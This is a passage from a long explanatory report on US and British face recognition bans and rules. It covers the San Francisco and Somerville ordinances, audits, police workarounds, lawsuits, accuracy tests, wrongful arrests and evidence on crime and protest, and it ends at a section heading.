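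A San Francisco department may buy a phone that unlocks by face if it makes the required written findings, but employees must unlock it with a code, because the exception ends when anyone uses the face function. Somerville's ordinance, read strictly, bars the city from even owning the phone, because it contains software that captures information about a face. An employee who unlocked it by face could in theory claim $1,000. A court would probably try to avoid that result. It might hold that checking an owner's face is not "surveillance", or rely on the fact that San Francisco's definition mentions verification and Somerville's does not. The state law's exception for police phones doesn't settle the matter, since it lifts only the state's own restrictions.

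Suppose the FBI, unasked, sends a city detective the name of a man whose face its software has matched to a picture from a burglary. In San Francisco, the detective may receive the message and the department must log it, but it is unclear whether the police may act on it. In Somerville, receiving the match by e-mail arguably doesn't count as "obtaining" it, but the ordinance forbids keeping or using it. The ordinance also requires the city to delete unlawfully collected data when it discovers them. If the man were later charged, deleting the match could conflict with the prosecution's constitutional duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence, since a doubtful match might do so. State law would let the detective receive the match, so only the city's ban could prevent it.

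If the bicycle shop were in San Francisco or Somerville, its owner could use face recognition to check every customer against the two burglars without breaking either ordinance. Section 220 would not apply either, because it regulates the police. If the owner called the police, officers in both cities could take the ordinary recording of the break-in, but a Somerville officer could not use the name that the shop's software produced. A San Francisco officer could receive the name if the officer had not asked for it. If the shop sent its alerts to the police station every day by agreement, however, the department could hardly call them unsolicited, and the agreement would also need the supervisors' approval.

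### Boston, Portland and the number of bans

Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020. The City of Boston's *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance* explains that the city did not use the technology but was upgrading its video analysis software and wanted the rule in place. The ordinance follows Somerville's model but covers the cases that Somerville left open. City officials may not ask or hire an outside party to run a face search for them. They may use evidence about a specific crime that came from somebody else's system, provided that no one in the city government requested it. Boston's ordinance is clearer than San Francisco's that police may act on such a match. Officials may also unlock their devices by face, which San Francisco still forbids.

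A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, let city officials use face recognition with the city council's consent. In January 2020 the council voted nine to none to replace that rule with a ban, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Portland, Oregon, went furthest when its council banned face recognition by city bureaus in September 2020 and passed a separate ordinance for private businesses, which took effect in January 2021. The ordinance bars private entities from using face recognition in "places of public accommodation", which include shops, hotels, restaurants and cinemas but not private homes or genuinely private clubs. It makes exceptions for systems that a law requires, for unlocking one's own or an employer's devices, and for face detection in social media apps. A person injured by a violation can sue the business for the actual damage or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever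 is greater, so a system that ran for 30 days could cost a shop $30,000 per claimant.

The bicycle shop's search for its burglars is lawful in San Francisco and Somerville but would be illegal in Portland. Portland also forbids some systems that European law allows. The concert hall that scans only ticket holders who choose the face recognition entrance can comply with the GDPR, but Portland's ordinance has no exception for consent.

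No official register of local bans exists, and the number in force in December 2026 is uncertain. After Boston's vote in June 2020, at least six Massachusetts municipalities had passed bans: Somerville, Brookline, Northampton, Cambridge, Springfield and Boston. Reuters reported in May 2022 that about two dozen U.S. state and local governments had passed laws restricting face recognition from 2019 to 2021. The number of local bans was lower, because that figure includes states and laws that only set conditions on its use. The figure is also out of date, because some places have since loosened their rules and Baltimore's ban, which also covered private businesses, expired at the end of 2022.

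## What happened after the city bans

The fullest account of how San Francisco applies its 2019 ordinance is an audit by the city Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (October 2025). The audit mostly concerns the approval procedure for surveillance tools. Most of what is known about breaches of the face recognition ban comes from police e-mails, journalists and a lawsuit.

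### What San Francisco's auditors found

The auditors used two small samples. To test the approval procedure, they examined one technology in each of 11 departments, out of the 22 with an approved use policy. To test the yearly reports, they looked at the 2022 and 2023 reports on one technology in each of 12 departments whose policies dated from 2021. Both were convenience samples, not random ones, so the results cannot be projected onto the whole city. The auditors checked paperwork and did not investigate whether any officer had searched for a face.

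By August 2024 the city had 53 approved use policies. Another 31 technologies that departments already used in 2019 still had no approved policy. The police owned 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. COIT, the committee that administers the law, blamed short staffing and the pandemic. It had received no extra money for the work and had assigned one full-time employee to it. San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time.

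Most departments in the first sample had skipped steps in the approval procedure. The auditors thought this did little harm, because the supervisors' normal process for passing laws already makes each policy public. They were more critical of the yearly reports. All 12 departments had submitted theirs on time, but some reports contained almost no information. The Fire Department wrote of its drones that "the technology has been used according to policy". The San Francisco police's report on their gunshot detectors gives only the number of alerts, so readers cannot tell how many were real gunshots. San Jose's 2023 report on the same kind of system shows that 172 of 270 alerts (64%) were real gunshots and 51 (19%) were false alarms.

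No office in San Francisco monitors whether departments report emergency uses or handle complaints properly. The auditors found six reports of emergency use, all from the police. Two were late, one by 8 days and the other by 45. The auditors could examine only the reports that departments had posted online, so they would have missed any emergency use that a department did not report.

The district attorney had exempted 26 technologies from the ordinance, and the sheriff had exempted 22. Both offices argued that the required disclosures would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors list face recognition software among the examples for each office, so the ban does not cover all of the city's law enforcement. The audit does not report how often either office uses the software.

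### Should riskier tools get more scrutiny?

The auditors mainly criticize the ordinance for requiring the same procedure for every tool it covers. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same steps as a drone capable of face recognition. San Jose, by contrast, first rates each proposed use by its purpose, the data it collects, and whether people know about it and agree. A low-risk use needs no written plan. A medium-risk use needs a plan that the public can comment on, and a high-risk use also needs public meetings and a review by the city council.

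The auditors recommended that San Francisco's supervisors amend the law to allow something similar. They also suggested that the district attorney and the sheriff could submit plans and reports with the sensitive parts kept confidential, instead of being exempt.

A later inventory supports the auditors' criticism. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) lists 93 technologies with an approved policy in March 2026. Of these, 36 are social media programs, at offices such as the public library and the Arts Commission, and only three belong to the police. Another 37 technologies were in use without a policy. The backlog has not necessarily grown from 31, because the inventory counts one shared Wi-Fi network eight times, once for each department that offers it. But 26 of the 37 belong to the police, including tools for extracting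 data from phones, so the city has made less progress with police technology than with social media programs.

The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation. It replied with two statements that are hard to reconcile: that COIT had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice", and that the city, for consistency, currently treats all surveillance technologies as having risk.

A better argument for a uniform procedure is that whoever rates the risk also decides which tools the supervisors discuss. San Jose's ratings come from an office within the city administration, which may be reluctant to obstruct other departments. A tool's risk can also change with its use. The Public Works plate readers, bought to deter illegal dumping, might have been rated a modest risk until the department asked to film drivers and passengers as well. A risk-based system would therefore need to require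 a new rating for any new purpose.

The San Francisco Public Press read the audit as a sign that the city might need more oversight, because the auditors had criticised the exemptions for law enforcement and the lack of anyone to monitor compliance. This reading is compatible with the auditors' proposal to do less work on harmless tools and more on dangerous ones. But voters had already loosened the rules for the police before the audit appeared.

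### What Proposition E changed

San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E in March 2024. Under the measure, the police no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras, fixed cameras in public places, or drones in vehicle pursuits. The chief of police can now authorise the fixed cameras. The police may also try any other new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors.

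According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, the drone exemption also covers face recognition on the drone's video. Proposition E did not repeal the 2019 ban, so an opponent could argue that the ban still applies to drones. If the Controller's Office is right, San Francisco's police may now use face recognition during a car chase, but not to look for the same driver in an ordinary recording the next day.

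The exemption for fixed cameras raises a similar question about whether the face recognition ban still applies. Under the code published by the City and County of San Francisco, "this Chapter 19B shall not apply" to their use by police, and the ban is part of that chapter. Taken alone, that wording would lift the ban for these cameras. But the ban is written to override most of the chapter, and the auditors do not mention face recognition among the things the exemption allows.

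The police have already used the one-year trial rule. In October 2024 they began testing a device that fires a GPS tag at a fleeing car, so that officers can follow it without a chase. The supervisors voted nine to one in April 2026 to give final approval to a policy for such trackers, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2026). By then the police had been using the device for more than 17 months, although COIT had recommended the policy a month before the trial began.

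The delay was lawful, because Proposition E only requires the police to submit a policy within the year. They may then keep using the tool unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. Under the 2019 rules, the police could not use a new tool without the supervisors' approval.

In its March 2026 inventory, the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology listed one tool that the police were testing, identified only as "Video Analytics with AI". The committee did not explain in the inventory what the software detects. If the software includes a face search, the police must not use that function.

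In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), a police officer says that crime fell by another 20% in 2026 and attributes much of the drop to drones. But crime has many causes, and a citywide total doesn't show how much drones contributed. San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026) reports that other departments still need the supervisors' approval for their drones, under a citywide standard that COIT amended in June 2026.

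### Shorter reports and rarer audits

The supervisors loosened the ordinance further in December 2024, voting 10–0 for an amendment sponsored by Aaron Peskin, who had also sponsored the original law. The amendment made reports shorter and due every two years. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), departments no longer have to report what a tool costs each year, or which outside bodies received its data and on what legal basis. But they must now give the date and place of every policy violation.

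The list of violations is an improvement if departments report their own violations honestly. The other changes remove useful information. The auditors want reports to show that a tool's benefits justify its cost, which is difficult if the reports don't have to state the cost. Without the section on sharing, the public also learns less about exchanges with other agencies, the subject of most disputes over the face recognition ban.

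The change from yearly audits to audits every five years also passed, as part of the July 2026 bill to clean up the city's codes. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a 7–4 vote at the first reading on 14 July, with surveillance audits still in the amended bill. The bill also received seven votes in favor when the board adopted it on 21 July, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

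Board President Rafael Mandelman defended the bill, saying it would relieve staff who write reports that often go unread. Mission Local reports that the clerk of the board objected that the bill was too broad, and that Supervisor Myrna Melgar used an AI model, Claude, to work out what it would change. Supervisor Jackie Fielder singled out the surveillance audits, calling their frequency "crucial to honoring civil liberties". Lee Hepner, who helped write the 2019 ordinance as Peskin's aide, told the San Francisco Public Press that in five years departments could erase surveillance data and the deadlines for lawsuits could pass.

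Hepner's objection is strong, although the city does not seem to have kept to the yearly schedule. The code had required an audit every year from the 2019–20 fiscal year. The San Francisco Controller's Office announced one in *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement* (August 2021), and the audit of October 2025 covered reports from 2022 and 2023. That audit left the changes of December 2024 for a future one. If the next audit comes five years later, in 2030, those changes will have gone unaudited for almost six years.

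### When another agency supplies the name

In 2020, San Francisco police investigating a gunshot sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a suspect from a photograph. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photograph through face recognition software and replied with a name. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, published in early 2021, quotes the centre's director as saying that the city's ban did not bind the centre and that it runs a face search for every identification request it receives.

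City officials insisted that the ban barred the police from using the match. The police replied that several officers had already recognised the man themselves. If so, the match made no difference, but an outsider can hardly verify this. A police spokesman told the Markup that from then on officers could not use a name that came from face recognition. The police thus accepted the stricter reading of the ordinance, which forbids them to use a match from any source.

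Officers nevertheless asked other agencies to run face recognition searches for them. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had made at least five such requests, some to the regional centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* says the police admitted making six requests and blamed two officers for most of them. The Washington Post also found that police in Austin, Texas, had made 13 requests to a neighbouring force, some of which led to arrests.

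Five or six requests in about five years is a small number for a big-city force, which suggests that the ban stopped most searches. But the count includes only requests that left a record and were found. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said of face recognition that "police are using it but not saying they are using it".

Some bans, as written, allow the police to get outside help with face recognition. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said the police could still receive information from face recognition: Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases and technology that "another government entity" operates. Councillor Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest because it "does not stop facial recognition". The bans in Boston,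 Madison and Alameda have similar language, though Boston's does not let officials request a search.

Northampton's ban contains no exception for face recognition results from outside sources, but people disagree about whether it forbids police to use them. The police chief said officers could use results from other agencies and from businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the ordinance forbids the city to spend any resources, including staff time, on face recognition. Easthampton's police would accept results from another police force but not from a shop.

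Some officials want police to keep access to face recognition through outside agencies. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts argued that such cases showed why police need the technology. An exception for outside agencies lets a city use face recognition to investigate a serious crime without building its own system. It also means the technology may still identify residents who were told their city had banned it.

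San Francisco and Austin both clearly forbid the use of information obtained from face recognition, Austin with some exceptions, but officers in both cities still asked for searches. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told the Markup that police can find it hard to trace a tip's origin and make sure that it didn't come from face recognition. Requiring officers to ask whether face recognition produced a tip, and to record the answer, would make a violation easier to prove.

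### The lawsuits

Secure Justice sued San Francisco in July 2024, claiming that the police had left several face recognition searches out of their annual reports and failed to submit 42 required use policies (KALW, 2024). Its director, Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, says the police ignored every notice to correct the violations. The auditors found fewer missing policies, for 22 police technologies, but that still means the police were far behind.

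An earlier case makes the claim about missing policies harder to win. During the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, San Francisco police watched live video from a private network of about 400 cameras for roughly a week without an approved policy. Protesters sued, and in February 2022 a judge ruled for the city, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco*. The ordinance lets a department keep using technology it used before the ordinance took effect in July 2019, until the supervisors pass a policy for it, and the police had used the same cameras at the 2019 Pride celebration. The protesters appealed, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)* (2020) now lists the case as closed.

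Under the judge's interpretation, a department that delays its policy can keep using an old tool without the limits a policy would impose. The December 2024 amendment then removed the deadline for submitting a policy. This problem does not affect Secure Justice's claim about face recognition, because the ban has no grace period for older technology.

In September 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy for private cameras that requires the police to report when they watch them live. The San Francisco Police Department's *Quarterly Report* (2026) lists 11 requests to do so in the first half of 2026. There is no comparable figure for the tools that still lack a policy.

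Supervisor Matt Dorsey, who sponsored the bill to stop the city paying successful plaintiffs' legal costs, says the present rule encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits". 48 Hills points out that most of the $70 million the city has paid since 2010 to settle lawsuits against its police concerned deaths, violence, excessive force and wrongful arrests. That total excludes the city's own defense costs, but the breakdown gives little reason to think surveillance cases are a serious expense.

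### Somerville's thinner record

Much less is known about compliance in Somerville. Its ordinance relies on lawsuits by residents and discipline by the city, and does not provide for an audit like San Francisco's. No violation has been publicised, which could mean that the police have obeyed the ban or that nobody has checked. A resident whose face the police had run through face recognition would have a good claim to at least $1,000, but would first have to find out about the search.

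State law provides a partial check by requiring police to send their search requests to a state agency or the FBI in writing. A formal request from Somerville's police should leave a record outside the city, but a name passed on informally by another agency might not. The dispute in Northampton is relevant to Somerville because Northampton's ordinance closely follows Somerville's. If a police chief can read that text as allowing results from outside, Somerville's strict wording may restrain its officers less than it was meant to.

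### Cities that tightened their bans and places that loosened them

Biometric Update reports that in 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans on police face recognition in 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont. Some places had strengthened their rules early. In November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, replaced a council ban with a stricter one that allowed people to sue for damages. In January 2021, Oakland, California, extended its ban to other biometric surveillance and to software that predicts crime.

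Virginia loosened its restrictions. A state law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. The legislature then did so, and since July 2022 police have been able to use the technology for specified purposes, including identifying someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. The software must have achieved at least 98% accuracy in a federal evaluation, with little variation between demographic groups. Police may not use it to track people in public in real time, and a match cannot serve as probable cause for a warrant.

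Virginia's current law resembles the European approach, since it lists permitted purposes and attaches safeguards. Its accuracy requirement offers less protection than it seems to, because a test on good photographs does not show how often the software makes mistakes with a blurred still from a shop camera. Its ban on live tracking protects passers-by more directly, since it applies regardless of the software's accuracy.

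New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in July 2022, when many residents were worried about violent crime. Police could then request a search for a suspect in a violent crime through a state-run centre, whose staff examined the possible matches. The rule allowed retrospective searches for particular people but did not provide for scanning crowds.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with a large camera network. More than 200 of its cameras compared passing faces with a watchlist, and an app showed officers where a match had appeared. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had suspended the automatic alerts in April while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance.

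After ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail that same month, Project NOLA's cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter, and police soon caught one. Civil-liberties groups objected that a private organisation had chosen the watchlist and scanned everyone who walked past, without the safeguards the council had required for a single search. The escape shows why police want live alerts, but the objection still stands, because the council could have authorised a search for escaped prisoners without allowing a permanent watchlist.

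The arrangement also shows a weakness in bans that bind only the city. Project NOLA owned the cameras and ran the software, so the police could deny that they operated a face recognition system, although they regularly acted on its results. San Francisco's ordinance would require the supervisors to approve a regular supply of surveillance data like this, and its ban would probably forbid the alerts altogether. In New Orleans, councillors responded in the summer of 2025 by proposing to let the police use live face recognition under new rules.

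## The evidence in the dispute over bans

The New Orleans council voted four to two to loosen its ban in July 2022, when killings had reached levels last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the decision "a tremendous stride towards greater public safety", Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The ACLU of Louisiana answered that the software was biased by race and sex, and that there was "absolutely no evidence" that bringing it back would reduce violence. Researchers and police forces have since published much more on both points, though the evidence is much better on accuracy than on crime.

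### What each side claims

Supporters of bans say that the software makes more mistakes with black people and women than with white men, so the groups the police already stop most often also bear most of the errors. They also fear that people may stay away from demonstrations if they expect the police to identify everyone there, even if nobody misuses the pictures. And they do not trust rules to limit how the technology is used, because people rarely find out that the police have searched for them, and the police can later add shoplifters to a watchlist drawn up for murderers.

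Opponents of bans reply that the findings behind them concern old software, that police now catch violent offenders they would otherwise miss, and that a law can allow some searches and forbid others. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) praises the rules in Virginia and New Orleans for allowing searches but not surveillance. Within about a year, however, New Orleans officers were receiving live alerts from Project NOLA.

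### The tests that moved the cities

Besides *Gender Shades*, councils could cite a test that the ACLU ran in July 2018. The group used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Eleven of the 28 (39%) were people of colour, who made up only about 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, which the company considered too low for police work.

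The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the largest early study in December 2019, after San Francisco and Somerville had passed their bans but before Boston passed its own. NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though a few showed hardly any difference.

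Industry groups replied that such ratios exaggerate the problem. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example in which the false match rate for black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%, or one comparison in a thousand.

The reply works for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison. A database search may take thousands, and each is another chance of a mistake. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an invented example. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. For a person who is not in the database, the expected number of false matches is:

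Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

About one in five searches for a woman produces a false match, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men. Some search programs do not compare faces one by one, so their false matches do not necessarily increase as the database grows.

### NIST's current results

For its current comparison of demographic groups, NIST searches about 858,000 visa-style portraits against about 728,000 border photographs. Because it lacks data on ethnicity, it uses region of birth instead. It sets the match threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database produce a false match, and applies the same threshold to everyone else.

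At that setting, one algorithm's false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, which implies a false match in about 40% of searches. Part of the gap arises because the database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women. After adjusting for that, the rate is still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of the European women.

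NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate and handle poor pictures increasingly well, but generally still make more false matches with women, African and Asian faces, and old and very young people. The differences in missed matches are much smaller. Critics have complained that NIST's photographs are better than those the police use. NIST answers that poor photographs increase missed matches, but that the differences in false matches between groups appear even with good ones.

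The software keeps improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, reports that it cut its identification errors in NIST's visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. In a slide presentation, Grother, a NIST scientist, shows broad gains between 2017 and 2026 and warns that users may keep running old algorithms. Opponents of bans are therefore right that the 2019 figures do not describe the best software of 2026, but a city still needs to know which algorithm its police use and at what threshold.

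### British tests at stated thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory has published the clearest answers to that question for Britain. It tested several police systems on the same 401 volunteers, using a balanced set of about 180,000 custody photographs as the database. The table combines its March 2026 results for Corsight's live system with those in its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which covers the software that searches the Police National Database, a national store of custody photographs. The last four columns give the share of searches that falsely matched someone who was not in the database.

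| System | Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live (Corsight) | 45 | 93.8% | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| Live (Corsight) | 50 | 91.7% | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| Live (Corsight) | 55 | 89.3% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Police National Database | 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Police National Database | 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
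| Police National Database | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a more typical live watchlist of 18,000 images, the rates in the first three rows fall to about a tenth of those shown. At threshold 50, black women still trigger a false alert about once in every 375 passes, more often than the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000. The National Physical Laboratory judged the system unfair at that threshold with 18,000 images, but acceptable with 1,800. At 55, the threshold Essex Police uses, it found no statistically significant difference between groups. But the few false alerts came from only three people, none of them white, which is too little evidence to show that the system treats everyone equally.

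An earlier test of the Met's system found the same pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 and above, but significantly more false matches for black people at 0.58 and below.

Missed matches don't follow this pattern. Corsight's system recognised black men most often, at 94%, and white men least often, at 86%, but the gap could be due to chance. In the national database, at a threshold of 0.90, where false matches disappear, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of black people. The stricter threshold removes the inequality in false matches but leaves a smaller one in missed matches, which mostly means that police miss more black suspects.

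### The threshold that police chiefs put back

A false match in the national database harms someone whose photograph is already in it, because that person may become a suspect in a crime that a stranger committed. The laboratory's results for black women at 0.80 are therefore serious. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test set, so the software has many more chances to make a mistake.

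Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

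In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points. However, the volunteers' photographs were sharp, and a strict threshold loses more correct matches with the blurred stills that police often submit. Some of the lost leads must also have been false. Nobody has published how many, so it is impossible to say how many useful leads police would have lost at the stricter setting.

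The data protection regulator heard about the bias only in late 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The government has bought replacement software from IDEMIA. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), the new software can be set to run with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This would give the police much less reason to choose a loose threshold, but they will still choose the settings.

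### Wrongful arrests

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police used face recognition software on a still from the shop's camera, and it matched the still to an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A detective then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the recording but not the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

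The photo line-up was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be, because the software had already searched a huge collection for the face most like the one in the still. A witness who then compares that face with five others that nobody chose for their likeness will tend to pick it, whether or not it belongs to the thief. A larger database makes this worse, because it is more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles the thief.

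Detroit adopted its first policy on face recognition in 2019, limiting searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions. In February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the software matched a still to an old arrest photograph and the victim picked her from a line-up. The policy allowed the search because carjacking is a violent crime, but it did not prevent the arrest that followed.

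*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites the Innocence Project's count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, six of which involved black people who were wrongly accused. This is a minimum, because suspects often never learn that police first ran a search. In Britain, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, which would also require a national count of searches. But they show that human review, which defenders of the technology offer as a safeguard, failed in the same way more than once.

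### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Police may not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record placing the person nearby. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The city also had to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

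Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three of the nine concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies. The police department attributes the decline to its stricter policy, BridgeDetroit reports.

Both sides can use these figures. Opponents of bans can say that Detroit brought the technology under control without one. But the rules worked partly because a court could enforce them, and the city agreed to them only after wrongful arrests and a lawsuit. Nine searches a year is also weak evidence that a police department needs the tool. Ramis Wadood of the ACLU of Michigan welcomed the decline but said the number "at the end of the day should be zero".

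### Does face recognition reduce crime?

The largest study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because cities adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare the change in crime after adoption with the change over the same period in cities that had not adopted it. This method, difference-in-differences, controls for fixed differences between cities and trends common to all of them. The researchers found lower rates of homicide and other violent felonies after adoption, and no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

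The result deserves weight, but it is odd that the reductions were greater in cities that adopted the technology earlier, when the software was far less accurate. Early adopters may have had more time to learn how to use it. They may also have been wealthier or better-run departments that bought cameras and crime-mapping software and hired analysts in the same years, and the method cannot easily separate the effects of those changes from the effect of face recognition. Comparisons of this kind can also go wrong when they use early adopters as the baseline for later ones. Finally, having the software is a poor measure of how much a department uses it. If a department runs 100 searches a year, as Detroit did, each would need to have a large effect to change the city's crime rate.

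A smaller study, Gao's University of Chicago thesis, reached a different result. Using Milwaukee for comparison, Gao found no link between face recognition and homicide, assault, robbery, sex offences or theft. With only one comparison city, a local event in either place could hide a real effect or create a false one. Gao recommends limiting the technology to non-violent crime, the opposite of the rule in Detroit and New Orleans. Neither study measures what happens when a city imposes a ban.

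### Figures from live deployments

British police publish more about live face recognition than American police do. The figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

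| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 170 | About 2,800 |
| British Transport Police pilot at London stations | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 | None made |

The Met's figures are the best evidence that live face recognition finds wanted people. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years after missing a court date over an assault, so ordinary methods had evidently failed to find her. The transport police spent £320,000 and arrested nobody, so buying the cameras does not guarantee results like the Met's.

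Arrest counts also don't measure how much crime the cameras prevent. The Met says crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21%. It offers no comparison with a similar district without cameras, and crime in one town centre can easily change that much for other reasons, including the extra officers who stand near the cameras. The same problem affects Rowley's suggestion, in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, that the technology helped bring London's murders down to 97 in 2025.

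Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the second claim is hard to accept. About 13.5% of Londoners are black. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been black, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving black people would be only about 1%, assuming that every passer-by ran the same risk. That chance would exceed 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, only if about half the crowd was black. The imbalance could still have arisen without a biased algorithm. False matches usually occur between people of the same sex and ethnic origin, so a watchlist with many black people on it will produce more false alerts for black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

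### Do people stay away?

The evidence on chilling effects is more limited, because it is hard to count people who stayed away from a demonstration. In a survey of about 1,000 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel in 2019, 57% found police use of live face recognition acceptable, but 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, however. The Met has since scanned millions of faces with no obvious drop in the number of people on the streets, but this shows little about protests, because shopping in Oxford Street carries no political risk.

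Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, though most concern online surveillance. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the American government monitors the internet, then asked all of them how willing they were to comment on a political news story. The reminder discouraged people from voicing opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly those who thought the surveillance was justified, which suggests that surveillance can silence even people who support it.

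*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied face recognition and protest directly by matching Chinese local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and fine weather, which normally brings people onto the streets, then led to fewer protests in places that had bought more. Using weather strengthens the study because local governments cannot control it. However, China's police can punish protesters in ways that American and British police cannot, so the size of the effect does not carry over to those countries. The study supports the claim that face recognition can suppress protest, but it cannot show that this would have happened in a city like Somerville without a ban.

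### If the software never made a mistake

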